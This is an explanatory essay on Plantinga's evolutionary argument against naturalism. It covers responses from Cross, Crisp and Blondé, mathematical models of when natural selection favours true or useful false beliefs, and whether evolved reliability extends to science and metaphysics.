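The main difficulty is that false beliefs don't always feel strange. Cross discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which scientists secretly move a sleeping man to a planet where everything has the opposite color. They put a device in his visual system that reverses the colors again. When he wakes, everything looks normal to him, but all his beliefs about the colors of things are false. Cross replies that such cases are possible but that N&E gives us no reason to think them likely.

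Plantinga could also point to his creature in the bathtub, which believes it is under a tree eating mangoes. Its world might seem orderly, and we can't rule out by introspection that we are like it. But Plantinga treated a creature's beliefs as independent of one another when he calculated a probability below 10⁻⁵⁸ for reliable minds, and that assumption doesn't fit this kind of orderly error. If Cross is right about how belief and experience go together, a creature with such a random mixture of beliefs would presumably find its experience chaotic. Plantinga would need a separate reason to think that evolution often produces minds that are wrong about almost everything in an orderly way.

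Cross admits that his argument gives our knowledge of our own experience a special role in resisting doubt, which some philosophers deny it has. He concludes only that Plantinga has not yet established the defeat premise, and doesn't claim to have shown that the naturalist is reliable.

### How far does the doubt spread?

A naturalist who can no longer believe R may not have to give up all her other beliefs. Fitelson and Sober point out that someone who can't believe that 90 percent of her beliefs are true might still believe that at least half of them are. This gap in the argument helps her only if she can tell which half to trust. Otherwise, she has no reason to think that any particular belief, such as her belief in evolution, is one of the true ones. Cross suggests that Plantinga could close the gap by defining R more weakly, as the claim that at least some of our faculties are reliable.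 Someone who could no longer believe this would have no faculty left to rely on, but Plantinga would have to show that even this weaker claim is improbable.

Other philosophers deny that evidence of unreliability undermines our beliefs to that extent. Cross reports Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument about cases where our ordinary evidence supports a belief but we also have evidence that our thinking is faulty. Any rule for such conflicts could itself come under suspicion in the same way, so we would need another rule, and so on without end. John Hawthorne gives the example of a child whose parents tell her something they know to be true. She keeps believing it even though other people tell her that her parents are wrong, and Hawthorne doubts that she stops knowing it.

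On Hawthorne's view, a naturalist who learned something from a person who knew it could go on knowing it after reading Plantinga. But the view also implies that a man who took XX and was lucky enough to have the gene could go on knowing what other people had told him. Someone who thinks the man should stop trusting his mind, even if he has the gene, will find this too lenient. A defender could answer that the man is being unreasonable but still has knowledge. That answer would not refute Plantinga's conclusion, which is about what a naturalist can rationally believe.

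### The loop

If the naturalist has a defeater for every belief, she also has one for the beliefs that led her to doubt her mind. Plantinga calls the result "the Dreaded Loop". It runs as follows:

1. She believes N&E and the probability premise, and so has a defeater for R.
2. She therefore has a defeater for all her beliefs, including N&E and the probability premise.
3. If she gives these up, she no longer has her original reason to doubt R, so she trusts her mind again.
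4. The evidence for N&E looks as good as it did before, so she returns to the first step.

Plantinga argues that a defeater for all her beliefs is still a defeater for R, so she can't regain her trust by pointing out that it also applies to her doubts and therefore cancels itself. He thinks she would end up like the skeptic David Hume described, who doubts his beliefs and also his reasons for doubting them.

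The man who took XX shows why the loop does not solve the problem. He could reason that his memory of taking the drug comes from a mind he no longer trusts, give up the belief that he took it, and conclude that he has nothing to worry about, but nobody would think this reasoning had protected him from the drug.

The loop also makes it hard to say what a person in this position should believe. Cross imagines a lottery with a billion players. The winner is left alone, and everyone else receives a form of XX that makes them forget taking it and gives them delusions exactly like normal experience. A woman wakes up remembering that she entered the lottery. If she believes that she lost, she must also believe that her mind is producing mostly false beliefs, so she shouldn't trust her belief that she lost. But she would be foolish to believe that she won, because her chance of winning was one in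 a billion. She can't reason her way to either answer. If the defeat premise is true, the naturalist likewise can't reason her way to an answer about naturalism.

### Would God's beliefs be undermined too?

In 2020, Perry Hendricks and Tina Anderson discussed whether similar reasoning would give God a defeater for his own beliefs. Theists think nobody designed God's mind. Suppose he asks how likely a mind is to be reliable, given only that nobody designed it. He might find this probability inscrutable, as the traveler did with the radio. He couldn't settle the question by consulting his other beliefs, because they all come from the same mind.

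A theist can answer that God is all-knowing by nature, so his mind is certain to be reliable. But God would have to rely on his own mind to know this, and a deluded being might believe the same thing about itself. If God can still trust his belief that he is all-knowing, then epistemic circularity is not always a fault, and a mind can be trustworthy without a designer.

The theist can still say that the naturalist is worse off, because God's reliability is certain given what he believes about himself, while hers is improbable given what she believes about her origins. This is a good answer if the probability of R given N&E is low, but it is less convincing if the probability is only inscrutable. Plantinga's complaint would then be that the naturalist can't estimate her reliability without relying on her own mind, but God couldn't estimate his without relying on his own mind either.

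## When does natural selection favor true beliefs over useful false ones?

Plantinga's imagined creatures show that a false belief could be useful, but not how often selection would produce one. Philosophers of biology have studied this question with simple mathematical models that compare how well creatures with different habits do on average in the same environment.

### When is a cue worth following?

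A creature that always does the same thing needs no information about its surroundings. In *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), a chapter of his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, Peter Godfrey-Smith asks when an organism does better to adjust its behavior to imperfect information than to ignore it. Elliott Sober examined the same question in a 1994 essay on learning and "a priori prejudice".

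Suppose a bird can feed in a valley or on a hill, and each morning only one has food. The food is in the valley with probability p, which is more than one half. A meal in the valley is worth V1, a meal on the hill is worth V2, and a trip to the wrong place is worth nothing. The bird also has a cue, such as the smell of the wind, that points to the valley with probability r1 when the food is in the valley, and to the hill with probability r2 when the food is on the hill.

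A bird that always flies to the valley gains p·V1 on average. A bird that follows the cue gains p·r1·V1 + (1−p)·r2·V2. Following the cue is therefore better if:

p·r1·V1 + (1−p)·r2·V2 > p·V1

Subtracting p·r1·V1 from both sides gives:

(1−p)·r2·V2 > p·(1−r1)·V1

The left side is what the bird gains when the cue correctly sends it to the hill, and the right side is what it loses when the cue wrongly sends it away from the valley.

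Suppose both meals are worth 1 and the cue is right 90 percent of the time wherever the food is. If the food is in the valley on 80 percent of mornings, the bird gains 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 by following the cue, so it should follow it. If the food is there on 95 percent of mornings, the bird gains 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and loses 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so it should ignore the cue. With equal payoffs and equal accuracies, the bird should follow the cue only if r > p, meaning that the cue is right more often than the assumption that the food is in the valley.

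We should therefore expect animals to learn from their surroundings only where conditions vary enough and the available cues are reliable enough. The value of each outcome matters too. Even when the food is in the valley on 95 percent of mornings, the bird should follow the cue if a meal on the hill is worth more than about 2.1 times a meal in the valley.

In this version, the cue's accuracy is fixed and flexibility uses no resources. Godfrey-Smith drops both assumptions in his next chapter, *The signal detection model*. In the 80 percent case, for example, following the cue gains the bird only 0.10 of a meal each morning, so a sense organ that used more than this to grow and run would not be worth having. Smead and Zollman (2009), in *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, considered environments that vary only because other animals change their behavior, and concluded that such variation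 is probably not enough to maintain flexibility when it uses resources. Once the population has settled into a stable pattern, an animal born with the right response does as well as one that learned it, without spending resources on learning.

None of this yet favors false beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a paper on whether AI systems have beliefs, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) distinguish environments where selection does not favor having beliefs from environments where it does not favor accurate ones. The bird that ignores its cue may have no belief about where the food is. If it does believe each morning that the food is in the valley, it is right 95 percent of the time, while a bird that believed the cue would be right only 90 percent of the time. When both meals are equally valuable, the habit that gets the bird more food is always the one that would go with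 more accurate beliefs. The better habit can go with less accurate beliefs only when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other.

### Better safe than sorry

Stich pointed out in *The Fragmentation of Reason* that an animal that wrongly takes a food to be poisonous misses a meal, but one that wrongly takes it to be safe may die. Suppose that one berry in ten is poisonous, that eating a poisonous berry lowers an animal's fitness by 100 units, and that eating a good one raises it by 1. Eating a berry then has an expected value of 0.1 × −100 + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1, so the animal should leave them all alone. If it does so because it believes each one is poisonous, nine out of ten of these beliefs are false. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss generalized the point in 2000 as error management theory, which holds that selection should favor a bias toward the less harmful mistake,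 even if this increases the total number of mistakes.

In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay object that caution does not require a false belief. They point out that people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. If these people had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they would bet that it wasn't. They look because they believe a car might be coming, which is true even if the road is empty. Similarly, the animal can avoid the berries because it believes they might be poisonous. We can't tell from its behavior alone whether it believes that they are poisonous or only that they might be.

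In 2001 the philosopher Christopher Stephens developed a model that, unlike the bird example, gives creatures separate beliefs and desires. This matters because a creature can use the same belief for several purposes. For example, a hunter who finds a root with a one in ten chance of being poisonous could eat it, or he could put its juice on his arrows and attack a dangerous animal. Stephens concluded that selection favors reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, but not all.

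| | If the root is poisonous | If it is harmless | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating the root | −100 | 1 | 0.1 × −100 + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1 |
| Hunting with its juice | 10 | −20 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × −20 = −17 |

A hunter who knows the real chance that a root is poisonous will neither eat it nor rely on it as a poison when hunting. A hunter who is certain that it is poisonous also refuses to eat it, but he hunts with it and usually gets hurt. The accurate hunter can be cautious in both situations because he weighs the same probability against the harm he risks in each. Odd desires could make up for the other hunter's overconfidence only if they were adjusted separately for each use of the root.

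The better-safe-than-sorry argument is strongest for a belief that guides only one kind of decision, or for a simple animal in which a single state serves as both belief and desire. The philosopher Bence Nanay takes an intermediate position, arguing that selection favors correctness in representations that directly guide an organism's actions, but not in all representations.

### Fitter creatures with more false beliefs

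In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober begin with creatures that all form beliefs about the same question and always do better by believing the truth about it. If the creatures are otherwise alike, the one with the fewest errors is the fittest. False beliefs then persist only because selection has no perfectly accurate creature to favor.

The result changes if creatures can differ in which distinctions they make. Roche and Sober compare two frogs that sometimes see flies and sometimes see small metal pellets. The safe frog has a single belief for both, "that's a fly or a pellet", and eats whatever it sees. It is never wrong, but it swallows every pellet. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets, sometimes fails, and eats only what it takes to be a fly. Trying to tell them apart pays if:

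(cost of eating a pellet) × (chance of meeting one) × (chance of recognizing it) > (value of a fly) × (chance of meeting one) × (chance of mistaking it for a pellet)

Suppose flies turn up on 20 percent of occasions and pellets on 30 percent, eating a fly adds 1 to fitness and eating a pellet subtracts 2, and the risky frog misidentifies each of them 10 percent of the time. Compared with the safe frog, it gains 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54 by refusing pellets and loses 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 by refusing flies. It is therefore fitter, although 5 percent of its beliefs are false and the safe frog's are all true. Selection can favor a creature that makes useful distinctions even though making them risks error.

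Roche and Sober also give a more extreme case. If pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet does 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does good, the risky frog can be fitter than the safe one even if it misidentifies 99 percent of both. On their figures, about 74 percent of its beliefs would then be false. The case supports Plantinga less than it seems to, because both frogs do terribly. On average the safe frog loses 49.75 each time and the risky one about 49.5, whereas a frog that never ate flies or pellets would lose nothing. A risky frog that made fewer mistakes would also do far better than either of them, so selection would favor the very inaccurate frog only if its rivals were even less fit.

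The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a more radical conclusion from other evolutionary models. He compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help the user without resembling anything inside the machine.

Animals can also benefit from error in contests with each other. Levinstein and Herrmann cite 2009 work by Smead describing interactions in which creatures gain an evolutionary advantage by misperceiving the payoffs. In a simple example, two animals find a carcass. If one fights for it and the other gives way, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they share it and get 2.5 each. If both fight, their injuries cancel out the benefit of the meal and each gets 0. An animal that sees this correctly gives way to a determined opponent, since 1 is better than 0. An animal that wrongly thinks a fight would leave it with 2 never gives way. Once the others have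 learned this, they give way to it, so it gets 4 because of its mistake.

The advantage shrinks as the mistake spreads, because mistaken animals meet one another more often. If a fraction m of the population is mistaken, a mistaken animal averages 4 × (1−m), and an accurate one averages 2.5 × (1−m) + 1 × m. These averages are equal when m is 0.6, so selection could maintain the false belief in 60% of the population. But the belief is only about the harm from fighting, and the animal still has to be right about where the carcass is and whether another animal is coming. An animal that knew the real harm but hated giving way would do just as well, so selection might change its desires instead.

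### The search for useful false beliefs

In 2009 McKay and Dennett reviewed the proposed cases of adaptive false belief in humans. To qualify, a case had to involve a real belief, and the belief had to help people systematically. This excludes lucky accidents, such as Stich's example of a man who would have missed a doomed flight if he had been wrong about the departure time. The false belief also had to be useful in itself, not just a side effect of a useful system. A smoke detector that gives false alarms may be better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves do no good.

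They had a general reason to expect few such cases. Anyone who can check a source of information soon stops being misled by it if it is always wrong in the same way. For example, people who wear lenses that invert or distort what they see are badly disoriented at first, but within days they adjust and move about almost normally. A lasting false belief therefore has to be one that experience seldom contradicts or that the rest of the mind cannot correct.

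Several candidates for useful false beliefs failed because they were not clearly beliefs. These included cautious behavior and the fear people feel on a glass platform over the Grand Canyon. Someone who trembles there doesn't really believe she is about to fall.

Delusions failed for a different reason. McKay and Dennett discuss a musician who was paralyzed in a car accident and came to believe that his former partner, who had cut off all contact, was still faithful to him. The belief may have saved him from despair, but that doesn't mean it would help him leave more descendants. His head injuries could also explain the belief.

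Some researchers have argued that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped our ancestors by keeping them from cheating when others might find out. In one experiment, students cheated less on a computer task after hearing that someone had seen a ghost in the room. But the experimenters didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts, so the story might have affected people who didn't believe it. In another experiment, reading words such as "civic" and "contract" made people about as generous as reading religious words did. McKay and Dennett concluded that the evidence was too weak to count religious belief as an adaptive misbelief.

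They also rejected the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. Someone who lies about where food is and comes to believe the lie can no longer find the food himself. They knew of no direct evidence for the theory. In a preliminary study by McKay and two colleagues, players in a game for money were, if anything, less likely to trust people who scored high on self-deception.

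The placebo effect, in which people recover after a sham treatment, came closer. According to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, the body holds back some defenses that drain its resources until there are signs of safety, such as the arrival of medical help, which in the past were usually accurate. A sugar pill triggers this system much as saccharin satisfies a taste for sugar, so the false belief is a by-product.

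### Positive illusions

The only remaining candidate was positive illusions, which are unrealistically favorable beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves. In one study, 95 percent of people rated their partners above average on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. If "average" means the median and the sample was typical, at most half of the partners could be above it, so at least 45 percent of the people in the study were wrong. In another study, 86 percent of parents rated their own child as having more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs help keep couples together and parents devoted.

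Their evidence on health includes a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, when there was little effective treatment. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. This is striking but not conclusive, because some men may have sensed a decline that the measures missed, which would explain both their acceptance and their earlier deaths. Longer survival with a modern disease also doesn't show that optimists had more children in the distant past.

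Later research suggests that a favorable view of oneself may matter more than an inflated one. In 2019 the psychologist Sarah Humberg and colleagues combined five studies, with 2,823 participants, that compared people's opinions of their own reasoning and vocabulary with their test scores. Most measures of psychological adjustment depended mainly on how highly people rated themselves, whether or not the rating was accurate, though overrating oneself had some separate effects. This fits McKay and Dennett's account, in which a positive illusion would be just as useful if it were true. A father who thinks his daughter is unusually clever will look after her just as well if he is right. The finding weakens the case that selection favored error as such. Psychological adjustment is also only an indirect guide to reproductive success.

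### How much error could selection produce?

In these models and cases, selection favors accuracy when a creature uses a belief to guide its actions, uses it for more than one purpose, and suffers if the belief is wrong. Being accurate also must not take too much time or energy. Accuracy matters less when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, when a belief affects mood or other people's behavior more than the believer's own choices, or when nothing is likely to contradict the belief.

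Boudry and Vlerick therefore criticize Plantinga for asking only whether our faculties as a whole are reliable. Selection can produce accurate beliefs on some subjects and biased ones on others. McKay and Dennett think selection usually favors true beliefs (the "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances"), and the exceptions they found are far too narrow to make most beliefs false. Someone who overrates his driving still knows which pedal is the brake. To care for her son, a mother who overrates him still needs to know who he is, where he is and whether he has eaten. Her flattering beliefs about herself and her family make up far less than a quarter of all her beliefs, too few to make her faculties unreliable by Plantinga's standard.

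Roche and Sober assume that the frog's beliefs are about flies and pellets, and McKay and Dennett assume that people generally believe what they say on questionnaires. Plantinga would dispute the first assumption. But a naturalist who thinks behavior limits what a belief can be about can take the models as a reason to expect creatures to have mostly true beliefs about the things they have to deal with.

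## Does reliability about food and predators extend to science and metaphysics?

The evolutionary models that favor accuracy concern things a creature has to deal with, such as flies, poisonous roots and rivals at a carcass. A follower of Plantinga can accept that evolution made human perception and everyday memory reliable but doubt that it made anyone reliable about whether there is a God, because being right about that did not help early humans escape predators.

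### Plantinga's concession and Crisp's version

Plantinga considers this possibility in his 2011 book. Brigham (2014), in *Darwinian Epistemology*, quotes his remark that perceptual beliefs may matter more to adaptive behavior than beliefs about "art criticism, or postmodernism, or string theory". For the sake of argument, Plantinga then replaces R with a narrower claim, that our faculties are reliable when they produce metaphysical beliefs. Metaphysics is the part of philosophy that asks what exists and what it is fundamentally like. *Plantinga's EAAN revisited*, a blog post, reproduces a version of the argument with the same restriction. In outline it runs:

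1. Given naturalism and evolution (N&E), the probability that our faculties are reliable about metaphysics is low or inscrutable.
2. A person who accepts N&E and sees this has a defeater for her metaphysical beliefs.
3. Naturalism is a metaphysical belief.
4. So she has a defeater for naturalism.

This argument requires much less than the original. Even if a naturalist is right that the content of beliefs affects behavior, and that a state that makes people walk to water is probably a belief about water, she may still have no reason to expect true beliefs on subjects that never affected her ancestors' survival. Nagel's doubt about evolved minds is partly of this kind.

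The philosopher Thomas Crisp developed his own version in a 2011 paper, "An Evolutionary Objection to the Argument from Evil". He claims that if atheism and evolution are both true, nobody can say how likely people are to be reliable about "recondite" philosophical questions, those that are abstract and far from everyday life. According to *Thomas Crisp's evolutionary argument against naturalism* (2021), a blogger's summary of another of his papers, Crisp reasons that human minds have changed little since people lived in caves, when abstract metaphysics would have been useless.

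Crisp also answers Bergmann, who defended the naturalist's trust in her faculties as basic common sense. Bergmann follows Thomas Reid, who thought that nature gave us a feeling of ridicule to warn us against denying what is obvious. According to Brigham, Crisp says he has no such feeling when he considers that his philosophical faculties may be unreliable. Given the "multitude of crazy views" that philosophers have defended, he finds the reliability of those faculties far from obvious. This is a good answer, because doubting that one can settle the nature of time by thinking about it seems sensible, unlike doubting that one has hands.

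An ability can be reliable even if selection never favored it. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so we did not evolve to read, yet most adults read street signs almost without error. Reading is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and philosophical reasoning could be one too. Crisp accepts that this is possible but sees no good argument for it. The comparison with reading partly supports him, because we know that reading is reliable because we can check it. A child who misreads a word soon finds out from a teacher or from a sentence that makes no sense. A defender of philosophical reasoning needs to explain how we could check that reasoning too.

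The restricted argument also raises doubts about itself, because its first two steps are philosophical claims about probability and about when one belief undermines another. Someone who comes to distrust all her abstract reasoning should distrust these steps too. Plantinga could reply, as he did about the Dreaded Loop, that a doubt which also applies to itself is no reason for confidence. But under the restricted argument the naturalist is in a better position than the man who took XX, because she can still rely on her memory and senses while she tries to resolve the doubt.

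### Beliefs that nobody can check

In *EVAAN* ("empirical verification argument against naturalism"), Blondé (2023) centers his argument on whether we can check our beliefs. He rejects Plantinga's original premise and argues that, given N&E, beliefs we can test by observation are often reliable. He argues that only metaphysical beliefs, which he defines as beliefs about whether certain kinds of non-natural things exist, are unreliable.

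Blondé explains the reliability of testable beliefs by how people judge one another. He suggests that our ancestors increasingly chose leaders and mates for their intelligence, and that the easiest way to assess it was to see whether someone was right about things others could observe. A cow might believe without harm that an electric fence is a poisonous snake, but a person who said so would look foolish. Similarly, if Paul had told his companions that a tiger was the signal for a race, they could have tested his claim by asking where the finishing line was.

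Blondé then gives three reasons why the same process would not have made people reliable about metaphysics. An ancestor with a true metaphysical belief had no way to demonstrate it, so it wouldn't have impressed anyone. Thinking about metaphysics takes energy, which was often scarce. Some metaphysical ideas, such as the idea that demons are watching, can also make people ill. He admits that this is a "just-so story", a plausible evolutionary account that nobody has tested.

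The story doesn't fit human history very well, since religious leaders have often gained power and admiration through claims that nobody could check. Blondé replies that if beliefs about the supernatural did help our ancestors, evolution built them in regardless of their truth, so they would be unreliable anyway. That is fair, but his premise then no longer depends on his three reasons. In both cases, it rests on the lack of any connection between the success of these beliefs and their truth.

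Blondé also points to naturalists' disagreement about several problems he considers simple, including whether there are many universes and how to answer the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In that puzzle, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Blondé thinks the answer is plainly one third, and that those who say one half distrust logic when they can't confirm its results by observation. But people disagree about the puzzle because they disagree about what such a probability measures, and people who believe in God have to answer that question too.

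One of Blondé's replies to critics creates a further problem for him. If naturalism is false, one might expect people to agree that it is. Blondé answers that naturalists may be "supernaturally predestined" to believe naturalism. But if so, supernatural causes give some people false metaphysical beliefs, and anyone who rejects naturalism has to consider whether she is one of them.

### Is naturalism that kind of belief?

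Some critics deny that naturalism is remote from experience. The blogger who summarized Crisp thinks it takes little abstract thought to believe only in what one sees. *More on Plantinga's revised EAAN* (2012) objects that naturalists such as Dennett regard their view as practical. In *What, however, is the EAAN?* (2012), the philosopher John Wilkins suggests that the nonexistence of gods could be an empirical conclusion, estimated from the evidence like any other.

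Whether they are right depends on which God the naturalist is denying. If a god sent rain whenever a certain priest danced, people could discover the pattern by recording dances and rainfall, which takes no special talent for metaphysics. They could not test for a god who made the universe and then left no trace. Naturalism, as Plantinga defines it, denies that either god exists. Ordinary observation can therefore count against some of naturalism's claims but not all of them, and the restricted argument applies with full force only to the part that observation can't test. A naturalist could give up that part and say only that she sees no evidence of a hidden creator. She would then be agnostic about such a creator, which would give Plantinga some of what he wanted.

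### From common sense to science

If the doubt about theoretical beliefs extended to science, the naturalist would have to doubt evolution too. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, argue that it doesn't. They begin with a "Milvian bridge", their term for a link between the truth of a kind of belief and evolutionary success. Such a link makes it reasonable to act on beliefs of that kind. The name jokingly refers to the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which the emperor Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true.

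Wilkins and Griffiths think there is a link between truth and fitness for common-sense beliefs. Being right about where things are can be how a mind increases fitness, so they think it is a mistake to say that selection favors fitness and not truth. They compare this to a mistake about frogs. Some frogs signal by waving a hind leg instead of calling. Biologists can ask whether selection favored the wave because predators can't hear it or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream. The second answer is probably right, since the species that wave tend to live near fast-running water. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favored the wave for being visible or for increasing fitness, because being visible was how it increased fitness.

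They add that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen. Selection would have shrunk an organ that uses so much oxygen if it did nothing useful, and they find it hard to see what its basic use could be other than tracking the truth. This step is less secure, because a brain can also be useful for controlling movement or managing friendships and rivalries, and some of that work may not need true beliefs. But defenders of the restricted argument already grant that everyday beliefs are mostly true, so they can't use this weakness.

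Wilkins and Griffiths accept that there is no direct link of this kind for science, since nobody's ancestors survived by doing calculus or understanding quantum particles. They propose an indirect link through common sense. Scientists support both their conclusions and their methods with data and arguments, which ultimately have to satisfy the same common-sense scrutiny as any other new belief. For example, a person can look through a telescope at a distant church tower, then walk to the tower and confirm that the telescope showed it correctly. This gives her an everyday reason to trust the telescope when she points it at Jupiter. She tested it using eyesight and memory that she owes to selection, even though selection had nothing to do with telescopes.

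This also answers an objection from a reader who commented on Wilkins's post. The reader pointed out that the distance to the Andromeda galaxy has never mattered to anyone's survival, so if usefulness is the test, astronomy fares no better than metaphysics. Wilkins replied that science as a whole has greatly increased human survival and that scientific beliefs could make a practical difference. The indirect link gives a better answer because it requires only that astronomers measured the distance by methods we have reason to trust, whether or not the distance itself is useful.

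Testing can produce reliable results even if people are very bad at inventing true theories. Suppose that only one new theory in a hundred is true, that a true theory passes every test, and that a false one has a probability of one half of passing each test, independently of the others. By the same calculation as for Merricks's telephone, a theory that passes ten tests has a probability of about 0.91 of being true, and one that passes twenty has a probability above 0.999. The inventors' poor judgment matters little here because the tests eliminate nearly all the false theories. Real tests are less independent and less decisive, but the example explains why someone can doubt theoretical intuition without doubting tested theories.

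The example assumes, however, that false theories tend to fail. Some false theories make the same predictions as the true one, or nearly the same, and no test so far would rule them out. Newton's theory of gravity passed almost every test for two centuries before Einstein replaced it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen compared the success of science to natural selection. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving ones predict well, and we need not suppose that they are true to explain this. This is Plantinga's doubt applied to theories instead of animals. Van Fraassen concluded that a person can accept a theory as correct about everything observable while remaining agnostic about the rest.

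A naturalist can accept evolution without refuting van Fraassen, because much of the evidence for it concerns ordinary objects, such as bones in layers of rock, and the theory says that ordinary animals had ancestors unlike themselves. The doubt about whether our evolved minds are reliable is stronger for claims about things nobody could ever observe.

### Does science come straight from intuition?

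Plantinga describes science as an extension of our ordinary ways of learning, and infers that if our ordinary faculties are unreliable, science must be too. In a related complaint, Boudry and Vlerick call this the "foundationalist fallacy", the assumption that any weakness in the foundations brings down everything built on them. The theory of evolution is the work of many generations rather than a single mind, and it depends on mathematics, written records, and instruments that detect what the senses can't. It even conflicts with intuition. People tend to think each species has a fixed inner nature, an idea Darwin had to replace with that of a varied and changing population.

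They argue that people can start with weak evidence and gradually become more confident as the pieces support one another. This works only if the starting point is somewhat better than chance. Suppose 101 people judge independently whether a statement is true. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. That falls to half the time if each has a 50 percent chance, and to about 2 percent of the time if each has a 40 percent chance. Cooperation therefore doesn't answer Plantinga's original argument, in which every belief has a probability of one half. It is a much better answer to the restricted argument, which starts from the premise that observation and memory are usually right.

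Psychologists have tested how far science differs from intuition. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and two colleagues showed university students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw a ball's path after it shot out of one end. With no force pushing it sideways, the ball goes straight. About a third of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and about half did so for a spiral tube. Many seemed to think the ball would keep curving for a while after it left the tube. McCloskey noticed that their explanations resembled the medieval theory of impetus, which held that a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out.

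In a 1983 *Scientific American* article, McCloskey described a similar question about a person who drops a ball while running. The ball keeps its forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point where the runner let go. Only 45 percent of the students knew this, while 49 percent said it would fall straight down and 6 percent thought it would move backward. McCloskey also had students walk across a room and drop a golf ball onto a target. Most of those who had never studied physics let go directly above the target and overshot it. Most of those who had taken a physics course correctly let go before reaching it.

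These results fit the restricted argument, which predicts that people perceive things well but have poor theories about what they perceive. The results may seem to support Plantinga's doubt, because if half of people are wrong about a dropped ball after watching things fall all their lives, it would be surprising if they were naturally good at explaining the origin of the universe. But McCloskey's students were wrong about a general rule, and could still catch a ball or get out of its way. In 1985, Mary Kaiser and two colleagues showed people moving pictures of a ball leaving a curved tube. Even people who gave the wrong answer from a still drawing tended to recognize the straight path as natural when they saw it in motion.

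The same experiments also show how we discover such errors. The students who dropped the golf ball could see where it landed, so nobody needed a reliable intuition about motion to find out that the common one was wrong. The physics course also seems to have helped. The errors are evidence against trusting untested theories, but they can't be evidence against physics, since physicists corrected them.

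But the correction doesn't remove the intuition. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution, heat and mechanics. Science and intuition agree about some of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", but disagree about others of the same form, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The students were slower and less accurate with the second kind in all ten subjects. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific training suppresses earlier intuitions but doesn't replace them.

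A delay doesn't prove that an old belief survives, since statements that contradict intuition could be less familiar. But the same pattern in ten subjects makes unfamiliarity less likely to be the whole explanation. If Shtulman and Valcarcel are right, a trained person still has the mistaken intuition and has to overrule it each time. The intuition does little harm in science, where people can take their time, write down their calculations and compare the results with measurements. It is more worrying in a subject without measurements, because a philosopher misled by intuition may never find out.

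### What corrects a metaphysical belief?

Metaphysicians can reject a theory that contradicts itself, and sometimes a scientific discovery counts against one. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought we could know without observation that space obeys Euclid's geometry, but physicists have since confirmed a theory of gravity on which it doesn't. Many rival theories, however, are self-consistent and fit all the observations. If naturalism and some form of theism made everything we observe equally probable, no observation would change the odds between them.

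Many naturalists think the odds have changed. People once explained lightning, epidemics and the variety of living things by supernatural causes, but scientists later found natural ones. Blondé considers a version of this argument by the philosopher Barbara Forrest and replies that the success of scientific methods doesn't prove that nothing lies beyond their reach. A parable from the physicist Arthur Eddington illustrates Blondé's point. A man who fishes with a two-inch mesh may conclude from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

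Blondé asks too much in demanding a proof, since a naturalist could settle for a high probability. The record gives her good reason to expect that the next puzzling disease will have a natural cause. It also counts against gods who were supposed to cause particular events, because people investigated those events and found other causes. But it provides little evidence about a creator whose only work was to make a universe with regular laws, since scientists would have had the same successes in such a universe.

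She might instead keep her metaphysics as close to science as she can. In *Naturalizing Metaphysics*, Chakravartty (2024) examines the hope that this makes metaphysical theories more trustworthy, and raises two difficulties: deciding which theories count as close to science, and deciding how close is close enough. Both matter here, because a theist who argues from the beginning of the universe, or from physical constants that seem suited to life, also starts from science.

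Theists have no easier way to check their beliefs. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that none of the leading evolutionary explanations of religion links the success of a religious belief with its truth. On one account, demanding rituals show that a person is loyal to the group. On another, people believe in invisible agents because they readily suspect that someone caused an event, since failing to notice an enemy is worse than imagining one. Either process would work equally well if there were no gods. Boudry and Vlerick add that belief in a designer fits our intuitive habit of seeing purposes everywhere, so Plantinga should apply his suspicion of evolved beliefs to theism first.

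A theist can reply that God may have arranged for people to have this habit so that they would come to believe in him. The evolutionary explanations don't rule that out, and coming naturally doesn't discredit a belief, since the belief that other people have minds comes naturally too. But this reply shows only that the habit might lead to the truth, and the theist would already have to believe in God to think that it does. Wilkins and Griffiths also accept that an evolutionary explanation of a religious belief doesn't remove any independent reasons someone has for it. Those reasons would be philosophical or historical arguments, and the philosophical ones depend on the abstract reasoning that Crisp doubts.

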